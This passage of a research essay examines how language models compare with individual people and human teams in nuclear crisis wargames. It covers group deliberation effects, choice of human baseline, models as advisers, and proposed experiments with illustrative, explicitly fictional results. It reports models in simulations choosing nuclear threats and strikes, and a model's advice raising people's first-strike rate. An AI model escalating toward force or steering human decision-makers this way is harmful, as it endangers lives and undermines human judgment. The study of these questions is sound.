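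Other experiments suggest that a model's reasoning doesn't replace discussion, even when the reasoning resembles one. QwQ and Qwen3, which reason before they answer, both became significantly more accepting of harm when they discussed moral dilemmas with copies of themselves, and Qwen3's shift was larger than those of four of the other models. The discussions should have changed little if the models had already debated the dilemmas internally. In Barkett and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini, which also reasons before it answers, cut its losses when alone but nearly always doubled down with a peer.

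A reasoning model alone is therefore better treated as a single player. It may give more considered answers than an older model, just as a person may give better answers after thinking for an hour than after a minute, but it has not had to persuade anyone else.

### Nuclear scenarios

The crisis simulations by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne can't show how discussion affects a model, because each state had only one agent making its decisions.

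*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) comes closer to simulating a nuclear team, though its setting is power stations. It had several models act as control-room crews in the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, to study how pressure from a superior and the silencing of dissent lead crews to make mistakes. The simulations had pass rates of 43.5% and 52.6% on a test of whether they looked realistic, and they roughly reproduced how long a decision was delayed. Both accidents are famous, so the models' training data probably included detailed accounts of them. The resemblance to the record is therefore weak evidence that the same agents would behave like a real crew in an emergency nobody has written about.

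Results from models deciding alone indicate which choices discussion could change. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave eight leading models expert-written scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The models nearly always avoided nuclear use but chose nuclear threats far more often. If a model deciding alone almost never chooses a nuclear strike, discussion can't make a team noticeably more restrained about strikes, though it could make one more aggressive. Discussion could make threats either more or less frequent.

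The benchmark also found that models often gave different answers to the same question, and that the most escalatory models were among the least consistent. Copies of such a model would start a discussion divided, so the result would depend on how they settle differences. If a model chooses a threat in 40% of its runs, five copies that decide by majority vote without talking would threaten about 32% of the time. Five copies that all follow the first speaker would be unanimous but would still threaten 40% of the time.

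Copies of a model that plays consistently would disagree less. In Payne's games, Claude's highest level of escalation in the median game was about 850, with or without a deadline, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Gemini's results ranged from conventional victories to all-out war by the fourth turn. Five copies of Claude might therefore agree before any discussion, while five copies of Gemini could start out divided. If so, discussion might matter for Gemini but not for Claude, even in the same game.

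### Which effects carry over and which way the error runs

Of the human effects that researchers have looked for, models have reproduced the shift toward accepting direct harm, the movement of partners toward each other and the tendency to yield to a majority. They have not reproduced group polarization in the one direct test, or the frequency with which human groups remain divided. The table gives the likely error if a researcher compares a team of models with a team of people and reads the gap as a difference between one model and one person:

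| Human effect | In groups of models | Likely error in a crisis game |
|---|---|---|
| Groups accept more direct harm | Present, possibly for other reasons | Models look too aggressive where a strike costs more lives than it saves |
| Groups polarize | Absent so far | Models look too mild where players lean toward force, too aggressive where they lean toward restraint |
| Partners compromise | Present, but the cautious partner gives more ground | Models look too willing to take risks |
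| Groups often fail to agree | Rare | Models look too aggressive if deadlock counts as restraint |

If discussion polarizes people but doesn't shift models' choices, as in the second row, a team of models makes exactly the same errors as the lone model in the earlier polarization example, and the researcher pays for the extra model calls without gaining anything.

In a game that opens in peacetime with cautious officials, all four errors either bias the comparison in the same direction or disappear. Discussion would probably make human officials of this kind more cautious and leave some teams deadlocked, but it would probably have neither effect on a team of models. A multi-agent study of such a game is therefore likely to overstate how much more aggressive a model is than a person. With hawkish players, the errors partly cancel, so a close match between model teams and human teams could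 be a coincidence.

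## Which human decision-maker a model should be measured against

Even when people and models play in the same format, researchers must still choose which people to compare the model with. The earlier council of two hawks and three doves escalates 28% of the time by majority vote, 70% under a hawkish leader and 20% under a dovish one. Its average member, deciding alone, escalates 40% of the time. A model that also escalates 40% of the time is 12 percentage points more aggressive than the voting council, 30 points less aggressive than the hawkish leader, 20 points more aggressive than the dovish one, and as aggressive as the average member.

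All of these results are correct. Researchers disagree about which one matters because they want the comparison for different purposes.

### The team

Governments usually hold meetings before they decide to mobilize, blockade or strike. A researcher who wants to know how a state would behave with a model in charge should therefore compare the model with the body it would replace. On this view, the deliberation effect belongs in the comparison. If human councils restrain their members and nothing restrains a lone model, the whole gap between them is an effect of handing over the decision.

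A team in a wargame may be the wrong benchmark for a model because it may not be the body that decides. In the Stanford game, for example, Lamparth and colleagues collected only advice to a president. Suppose teams recommend opening fire 60% of the time, and a president accepts two-thirds of those recommendations and never fires without one. The state then fires 40% of the time. A model that fires 50% of the time would do so less often than the teams recommend but more often than their government does.

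A single committee is also a weak baseline, because another committee may behave differently. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 game about Taiwan that pitted a human National Security Council against one run by an unmodified GPT-4. The human council consistently tried to raise the stakes and show that it would confront China directly, while GPT-4 played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This is the opposite of the pattern in most headlines about AI and nuclear war, but one committee is not enough to estimate how often human committees escalate.

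### The leader who has heard advice

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and no adviser has a veto. In more personal regimes, one person may control much more than nuclear use. A test of what a model would do in such a leader's place should compare it with a person who listens to advisers and then decides. The model should receive the same advice, since otherwise the person has information the model lacks.

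The George Mason game in which ChatGPT played Russia shows what can go wrong when a researcher models a committee but the state has a dominant leader. The prompt included nothing about Putin's decision-making style or tolerance for risk. Wolfe concludes that the prompt represented Russia as an institution instead of a regime, and that ChatGPT acted like a rational bureaucracy as a result. For example, ChatGPT never contacted another head of state directly to pressure him, and it didn't swing between restraint and sharp, disproportionate action the way the experts said Russia historically has.

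Average severity can hide that difference. Suppose a committee chooses actions of severity 4 on each of five turns, while a leader chooses severity 1 on four turns and 16 on the other. Both average 4, but if 10 marks the start of open war, only the leader has started a war. Wolfe recommends giving the model a profile of the leader that includes his triggers and when he would overreact.

This target is hard to use because researchers can't recruit the leaders. A student or a retired officer playing the president has the authority but not the temperament, and the range from 20% to 70% in the council example shows how much the choice of stand-in can matter. Measuring against a leader is also expensive, because every decision requires a team of advisers. The person with formal authority may not be the source of the decision, either. In the meetings that Jost and colleagues studied, the advisers'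 hawkishness predicted conflict and the president's did not. That finding probably applies less to a nuclear alert, when a president may have only minutes to consult anyone.

### The person deciding alone

The closest human equivalent of one model call is a person who reads the same briefing and fills in the same form. Comparing the two removes the effects of discussion and voting rules, which researchers must do to draw conclusions about the model itself.

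In *AI-nuclear integration*, the summary of an undergraduate thesis, Tao compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with individual people. In an online experiment, 113 people each judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. They had 105 seconds per crisis to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Each model took the same test ten times in each of three conditions. Across all scenarios, both models struck more often than the people, although GPT-4's difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-3.5 tended to strike once it put the chance of an enemy launch above about 54%, compared with about 61% for GPT-4 and the people.

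These models are old, and the result varied with the scenario. In the last crisis, where the indicators looked fairly safe, 8.8% of people without AI advice struck first and neither model did. Ten runs are too few to tell those rates apart, since a model that strikes 20% of the time would produce ten peaceful runs about one time in nine.

One objection to this target is that no government leaves a nuclear crisis to one isolated person filling out a form under a time limit. Another is that a model call may not resemble one mind as closely as it seems. Repeated runs capture only the randomness in one model's answers. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak 100 times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. Ten runs of GPT-4 are therefore closer to ten answers from one respondent than to ten people, although a researcher can still fairly compare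 the model's rate with the average person's.

### People with a model as adviser

In a crisis, people are most likely to use a model as an adviser. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects leaders to be reluctant to delegate their final decision to an AI assistant, Payne foresees models supporting human strategists, and Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, expects humans mostly to keep the final say over nuclear force. If they are right, how often a model escalates by itself matters less than how much its advice changes what people do.

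The gap between a model's choices and a human team's can be much larger than the effect of the model's advice on the team. Suppose human teams escalate 20% of the time without a model, and the model recommends escalation 60% of the time. If the teams adopt its recommendation in a quarter of cases and otherwise decide as before, they escalate 30% of the time (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60%). The model and the teams differ by 40 points, but the advice raises the teams' escalation rate by only 10 points. If the teams adopted every recommendation, their rate would rise by 40 points.

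Having the final say also doesn't guarantee that people use it. Rautenbach cites reports that Israeli officers who used a targeting system called Lavender in Gaza sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target. Those reports come from six unnamed officers and remain largely unverified.

In Tao's experiment, some participants received this kind of advice in the form of a risk assessment that they believed came from a military AI system. In the last scenario, it put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first, although the indicators did not look alarming. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% struck, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail badly in an earlier scenario. With 113 participants, these percentages match 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The 23-point effect of the reliable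 AI's advice has a margin of error of about ±18 points, so it is probably real but could be small.

Voting would not necessarily protect a team from bad advice of this kind. If five such people voted independently and the majority won, 0.6% of teams without the AI would strike, compared with 18% of teams whose members had all come to trust it. Voting lowers the strike rate both with and without the AI, but it raises the ratio between the two rates from less than four to about 30.

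Tao's experiment can't show that people defer to machines in particular, because it had no condition in which a human analyst gave the same assessment. It may also matter that about two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a United States Military Academy sample with the general public and found the military sample less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

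No published experiment appears to have had human crisis teams play the same game with and without a model's advice. Rautenbach calls for wargames that vary whether players have AI decision support. The nearest work in a military setting is a trial that the NATO Joint Warfare Centre ran in November 2025 to learn whether people and AI could work together in wargames. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the trial, which assessed what language models can do across the various jobs in a wargame, not whether they make a team more aggressive.

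Experiments on other tasks suggest that a model can change a group's discussion more easily than its decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and his colleagues (2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that had to choose a city for a sporting event. Each member held different facts, so the groups needed to pool them to find the best choice. Groups with GPT-4o as a facilitator shared more information than groups without one, but neither the model nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decisions.

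In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided a donation budget among charities. A model facilitator did not significantly increase consensus, but it measurably steered the groups. Participants still preferred having it, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither the survey answers nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. A crisis team might likewise report that a model helped everyone be heard without noticing that it also moved them toward a particular option.

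It also matters whether a model helps the team as a whole or its members individually. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared both kinds of help with no model in groups of three. Group-level help was best at bringing out the facts that favoured the right candidate, while individual help was better at helping groups reach the right decision with limited knowledge of those facts. A council with one shared screen and a council whose members each consult a private assistant may therefore need separate tests.

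All three of these experiments used a model to guide discussion. An adviser that recommends a missile strike may influence the outcome more. Carnegie thinks an assistant could reduce groupthink by challenging leaders' assumptions, but could also make it worse.

Using a mixed team as the target has the drawback of measuring the people and the model together. If teams with a model escalate more, the model's output may have included arguments for force, or it may have reassured members who already favoured force. The human comparison group also differs from the others because it consists of similar people who play without the model, rather than people who play in its place.

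### Games with no human players

In the War on the Rocks article *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of Berkeley, who both run wargames, argue that games played entirely by models are not wargames. They therefore reject the comparison before the question of which human to use arises.

Panda and Reddie start from the purpose of wargames. No two states have fought a nuclear war, so researchers put people into imaginary crises to see how they judge under pressure. The players bring professional habits, tacit beliefs and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview, and the discussion after the game helps to explain their actions. Panda and Reddie say that treating a contest between models as a wargame is a category error, because it confuses a method for studying human thinking with a search for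 the best move. One of their examples of what wargames can teach is whether being in a team makes players more or less aggressive. A game without people can't measure this deliberation effect in people.

Panda and Reddie add that a model's readiness to escalate is a poor guide even to what people think about nuclear war. Models learn from published writing on strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that seldom reach the training data. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and admit that nobody knows how much each influence affects a model. League and Dawson's games are evidence against the explanation, since the models turned to nuclear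 weapons after their goal changed but their training data did not, but there were too few games to refute it.

Panda and Reddie do see uses for models in wargames. A model could write scenarios, answer players' requests for information, suggest how an adversary might respond, or search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. In each case, people still make the decisions that the researcher studies.

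League and Dawson replied in the same publication in September 2026. They agree that games between models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight. But they want to study the models' behaviour for its own sake, because they expect human-AI teams to make more strategic decisions in future. They would therefore define wargaming as a way to study how decision-makers think, whether or not they are human. They ask whether a game would stop being a wargame if Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, played in it.

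Researchers already use the word "wargame" in different ways. Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors require human players, whereas *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) applies the word to a political crisis game that models play automatically. The choice of word doesn't change any result. Payne's results show how particular models behave under one set of rules, whether or not the games count as wargames, and Panda and Reddie accept that such work can teach us about "machine psychology".

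The dispute matters for claims such as "models escalate more than people". A game without human players provides no evidence of how much people escalate, and Panda and Reddie are right about this even if League and Dawson are right about the definition. The claim is also too broad about models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple interventions by the user greatly reduced escalation, so an escalation rate applies to a model with particular instructions, not to models in general. A defensible claim would name the model, the scenario and the people, as in "GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear strike more often in this game than American officers did when each decided alone."

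Even a close match with people wouldn't show that a model thinks as they do. When League and Dawson had models play Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, which suggests that the models were reproducing history. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that a model that could mirror human decisions in a wargame would still fail to capture how weird people are. League and Dawson would compare models with human players to learn whether they play alike and which decide better in which scenarios, without assuming that the human moves are correct.

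The claim a researcher wants to make therefore determines whom to recruit:

| Research question | Human comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does a model escalate more readily than a person with the same briefing? | People of the relevant profession, each deciding alone |
| Would a state escalate more if a model replaced its council? | Teams that use the council's decision rule |
| Would a model in the leader's place choose differently? | Leaders who decide after hearing the same advice as the model |
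| Does a model's advice make a government more aggressive? | Similar teams without the model, and teams with a human adviser |
| Do a model's goals, menu or prompt change how often it escalates? | None |

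## Experiments that would separate deliberation from being a model

One experiment could supply most of these comparisons by having people and models play the same crisis in the same four formats, which would give eight groups of results. No published crisis game appears to have covered all eight, although researchers in several fields have covered some.

### Eight cells on one scenario

In the solo cells, players decide alone. In the voting cells, five people or five separate copies of a model exchange messages and then vote. In the leader cells, they exchange messages, and a member the researcher has picked at random decides. A computer builds the nominal teams from the solo answers, so those cells need no additional players.

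The menu could be a ladder of ten steps from a public apology to a nuclear strike, with step 6 and above counting as escalation. Each player or team chooses one step, so a committee can't combine its members' favourite measures as it can on the Stanford menu. Voting teams take the median of their members' choices. The median of five choices is step 6 or higher if and only if at least three of the choices are, so the earlier formula for majority votes applies whichever step the researcher sets as the threshold for escalation.

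The researcher has to score every cell the same way to compare them. Barkett and colleagues tested o4-mini in nearly a full set of formats but scored them in different ways. As a lone adviser, it endorsed none of 500 plans to put more money into a failing division, whereas 46.2% of the pairs with a boss and an adviser ended in further commitment. That difference may not be an effect of discussion, because the lone adviser was judging someone else's plan and the pairs were making their own.

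A pilot should check that solo players don't escalate nearly always or nearly never. In the Stanford game, human teams that were aggressive on the first move were aggressive on the second 94% of the time. GPT-4o's simulated teams were every time, which leaves no room for discussion to raise the rate. After a de-escalatory first move, 65% of human teams were aggressive on the second, so the two moves made by each of Lamparth and colleagues' 48 teams can't be counted as 96 independent decisions.

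The game should be short. Rivera and colleagues ran 14 turns because they learned too little about the models from fewer turns, and more turns cost too much. A human team that spends 20 minutes on each turn would need nearly five hours to play 14. One or two decisions are more realistic, though researchers would learn less about how a crisis unfolds.

Solo players should have as much time as the teams, and should write a short memo before choosing so that they also work through their reasons. Players should be randomly assigned to formats, and all the formats should run in the same setting. Kim and colleagues ran some of their solo sessions online during the pandemic but all except one of their team sessions in person, so the setting could account for part of any difference they found between individuals and teams.

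League and Dawson recommend using a single model version throughout a study, because a company may update its model partway through. They also point out that wargames give players a strong bias toward action. If that bias affects every cell equally, it cancels out when one cell's result is subtracted from another's.

### An invented set of results

The escalation rates below are fictional. They assume 530 people playing alone, 160 human teams in each team format, and thousands of runs for each model cell.

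| Format | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 40% | 60% |
| Nominal team of five, majority vote | 32% | 68% |
| Team of five that discusses and votes | 22% | 74% |
| Team of five with a leader | 34% | 63% |

A study of the usual kind would have only the lone model's 60% and the human teams' 22%, and would report that the model is 38 points more escalatory. The other cells divide that gap into three parts. Being a model accounts for 20 points, the difference between the solo cells. The voting rule accounts for 8 points, the difference between people alone and nominal human teams. Discussion accounts for 10 points, the difference between nominal human teams and teams that talked. The voting rule and discussion together make up the human deliberation effect, which is 18 points, or almost half of the gap.

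Comparing teams with teams makes the gap larger. The model teams escalate 74% of the time, 52 points more than the human teams. Nominal teams differ by 36 points, because majority voting moves the two solo rates further from 50% in opposite directions. Discussion adds the other 16 points by lowering the human rate by 10 and raising the model rate by 6. Those 16 points are an interaction, meaning that the effect of discussion depends on the kind of player.

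There is no voting in the leader cells. A leader picked at random and given no advice would escalate at the solo rate, so advice lowered the human escalation rate by 6 percentage points and raised the model rate by 3.

The 20-point difference between a lone model and a lone person has a margin of error of about ±4 points. The 10-point effect of human discussion is less certain, with a margin of about ±10 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero even in this fairly large study.

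### How many players it takes

To detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, a researcher needs roughly this many independent decisions in each cell:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. If people alone escalate 30% of the time and teams 45%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 decisions per cell. A team of five makes one decision, so the team cell needs 800 people and the solo cell another 160.

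Testing whether discussion affects people and models differently takes nearly twice as many decisions per cell, because four uncertain rates enter the calculation instead of two. But model runs are cheap, and a researcher who runs each model cell 2,000 times removes most of the uncertainty on that side. The human cells then need little more than they did before:

| Question | Decisions per human cell | People needed |
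|---|---|---|
| Do teams escalate more than people alone (45% against 30%)? | 160 | 960 |
| The same, with more solo players and fewer teams | 251 solo, 122 team | 861 |
| Does a 15-point effect in people disappear in models, with equal cells? | 306 | About 1,840 |
| The same, with 2,000 runs per model cell | 173 | About 1,040 |

Payments to 960 people would total about $31,000 at the average rate Kim and colleagues paid, about $32 each for a 90-minute session. Experts are much harder to recruit. Schneider's International Crisis Wargame took three years, even though some of its players were students.

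The 48 teams in the Stanford game are the largest expert sample in a direct comparison with models, but they are too few to reliably detect a moderate difference between teams and individuals. If 48 more experts had played alone, the study would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 30% among individuals to 45% among teams. For an 80% chance, the team rate would have had to reach about 57%. A small sample can detect a very large effect. In the experiment on removing options from other people's menus, 40% of students interfered when deciding alone and 11% of pairs did, and about 32 decisions per condition would be enough to detect that difference. Small effects need much larger samples, since halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample required.

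Nominal teams also need more solo players than they seem to. The majority formula turns an error of 2 percentage points in a solo rate of 40% into an error of about 3.5 points in the nominal rate. It takes around 530 solo answers to estimate the nominal rate as precisely as 160 real teams would give the real-team rate, so the invented study has that many people playing alone.

Experiments that vary the game itself can be run with models alone. League and Dawson propose varying whether a model picks from a menu or writes its own moves, and whether it sets its own goals or receives them. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 320 runs split evenly among the four combinations, the test of each factor has 160 runs on each side, which is just enough to detect a 15-point effect.

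### What each view predicts

In the invented results, people alone leaned toward restraint and discussion made them more restrained. Both the polarization view and the view that good discussion restrains a team predict this result, so a single crisis can't separate them. The experiment needs a calm version of the briefing, in which most people alone choose low steps on the ladder, and a tense version, in which most choose high ones. China's response is a promising detail to vary. It was the only one of the three details Lamparth and colleagues varied that changed the human teams' choices, and it also changed the choices of all three models.

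The outcome measure also has to include how severe the choice was. If four of five members favour escalation before they talk and all five do afterwards, the group may have polarized, but a majority vote gives the same result both times. The team's median choice on the escalation ladder, however, might rise from step 6 to step 8.

All four views accept the arithmetic of nominal teams, and none of them says how a lone model compares with a lone person. They differ on the cells in which players talk:

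| View | Human teams that discuss and vote | Human leaders after advice | Models that discuss | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion pushes people toward extremes | Milder than nominal teams in the calm version, more severe in the tense one | Move further the way their advisers lean | No prediction | Teams end nearer the middle of the ladder than nominal teams |
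| A well-run group restrains escalation | Milder than nominal teams in both versions | Milder than the same leaders alone | No prediction | Teams that argue openly are no milder than nominal teams in the tense version |
| Groups repeat individual biases | Respond to the change of version as people alone do; on the stronger reading, escalate equally often too | The same | No prediction | Teams respond clearly more or less than people alone; for the stronger reading, a clear gap in rates |
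| A model's written discussion can stand in for a team | Whatever people do | Whatever people do | Shift as far as people do, in the same direction | Shifts in opposite directions, or of clearly different sizes |

Testing the last view requires an extra model condition, in which one model writes the whole discussion. The experiment should also include the control that the Stanford study lacked, an equally long analysis in a single adviser's voice.

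The stronger claim that groups and individuals escalate equally often is the hardest to confirm. If people alone escalate 40% of the time, majority voting lowers the team rate by 8 points, so discussion would have to raise it by the same amount for the two rates to match. A study may also find no significant difference because it is too small. To show that two rates near 30% lie within about 5 points of each other, a researcher needs about 645 decisions in each cell, which means more than 3,200 people in teams. With 160 decisions per cell, the margin is ±10 points, too wide to rule out an effect as large as the hypothetical one above.

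Researchers have already run parts of these experiments with human participants. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* covers three of the four formats but tests for biases, not the choice to escalate. Kim and Palfrey's team games separate voting from talking. In *Group Play in Games and the Role of Consent in Network Formation*, Charness and Jackson had groups vote in some games and let one member choose for the group in others.

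### Private votes before discussion

Researchers who can't run the whole design can get much of its value by asking each team member to choose privately before anyone speaks. This gives a solo answer from every player, and each team's answers can be combined into a nominal decision to compare with the one it reaches after discussion. Because each team serves as its own comparison, the study needs fewer teams. If discussion turns 20% of teams toward escalation and 5% toward restraint, the escalation rate rises by 15 points, and about 80 teams would be enough to detect the change. With 48 teams, the chance of detecting it would be nearly 60%.

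The drawback is that a private vote may commit the player to a position. An officer who has just ticked "blockade" may defend it more stubbornly than one who arrives undecided, and experiments on repeated expression suggest that stating a view can strengthen it. No experiment with crisis games appears to have measured this effect. Researchers could test for it by leaving the form out for a random half of the teams and comparing the final decisions, but with 80 teams in each half they would detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

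Players should also vote before they learn that they will join a team, since expecting a discussion can make people more cautious. Their votes should stay hidden from teammates, because polls within the team set off bandwagons in Kim and Palfrey's games. In the jury experiments that Kim and colleagues review, people who needed a unanimous verdict voted strategically, considering when their own vote would matter instead of simply reporting their opinion. A straw poll beforehand reduced this and moved the results closer to those under majority rule. A show of hands at the start of a wargame is therefore part of the discussion and can't serve as a baseline.

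### Nominal teams and several decision rules

A study that has only solo answers can still build nominal teams from them. International relations has a close precedent in work by Brad LeVeck, one of the researchers behind the hawkish-biases experiments, and a co-author. UC Merced's *LeVeck in ISQ* (2018) reports that larger groups that voted in ultimatum games avoided costly breakdowns more often than individual foreign policy experts. In an ultimatum game, one side proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose five negotiators would offer $2, $4, $4, $5 and $5 out of $10 to an opponent who rejects anything under $3. One of the five would fail alone, but a team that offered the median, $4, would get a deal.

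A researcher with individual answers can also report the human result under several voting rules. If people escalate 40% of the time alone, five-person teams would escalate 32% of the time under majority rule, 1% if escalation needs all five votes, and 92% if it needs only one. A model that escalates 60% of the time is more escalatory than the first two kinds of team and less escalatory than the third. If a paper's main finding holds only under majority rule, the paper should state that.

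These calculations assume that people would vote the same way under every rule, but Kim and colleagues found that they don't. In all four versions of their crisis game, members of weak threatened countries were less likely to vote to fight when a single vote could start the fight than under majority rule. Members of the country that had made the threat were more likely to do so. A nominal team is therefore most reliable for the voting rule that players believed they were using.

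Real teams can play very differently from teams whose play is calculated from individual answers. Charness and Jackson studied the stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating on a risky plan but each can choose a safe option alone. The voting rule completely determined which outcome the groups settled on, regardless of the payoffs, while payoffs mattered much more to individuals. Anyone who predicted the groups' play from individual answers could therefore have wrongly expected them to respond to payoffs.

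### Coding what teams say

Transcripts can show how a team reached its decision, which can't be seen from the decision alone. In a crisis game, for example, two teams may both choose a blockade, one to buy time for talks and the other to prepare a strike. Cooper and Kagel read the dialogue of teams playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and classified each team's strategy. A standard statistical method that infers strategies from choices put more weight on tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The dialogues pointed more to grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then never cooperates again. The teams had mostly improvised, with simple plans for the first few rounds.

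Coders could apply the same definitions to human and model discussions and count how often a speaker objects to a proposal, how often the objection lasts beyond one turn, and how many arguments appear that were neither in the briefing nor made earlier. The counts would measure the "farcical harmony" of the Stanford simulations and help explain any shift. If human teams shift more when they hear more new arguments, while copies of a model shift as far with hardly any, the two are probably shifting for different reasons.

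Two people should code each transcript, but their raw agreement can be misleading. If each marks 10% of turns as dissent, they will agree on 82% of turns by chance, so 90% agreement is less than half of the possible improvement over chance. Coders may also recognize a model's prose and expect the model to be agreeable. Rewriting every discussion as plain notes before coding would hide some of the style.

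Dissent is not randomly assigned. A team that starts out divided will argue more, and the initial division may itself change the decision. If members vote privately before the discussion, the researcher can compare teams that began with the same split, such as three members for a strike and two against, and see whether those that argued longer ended up lower on the escalation ladder.
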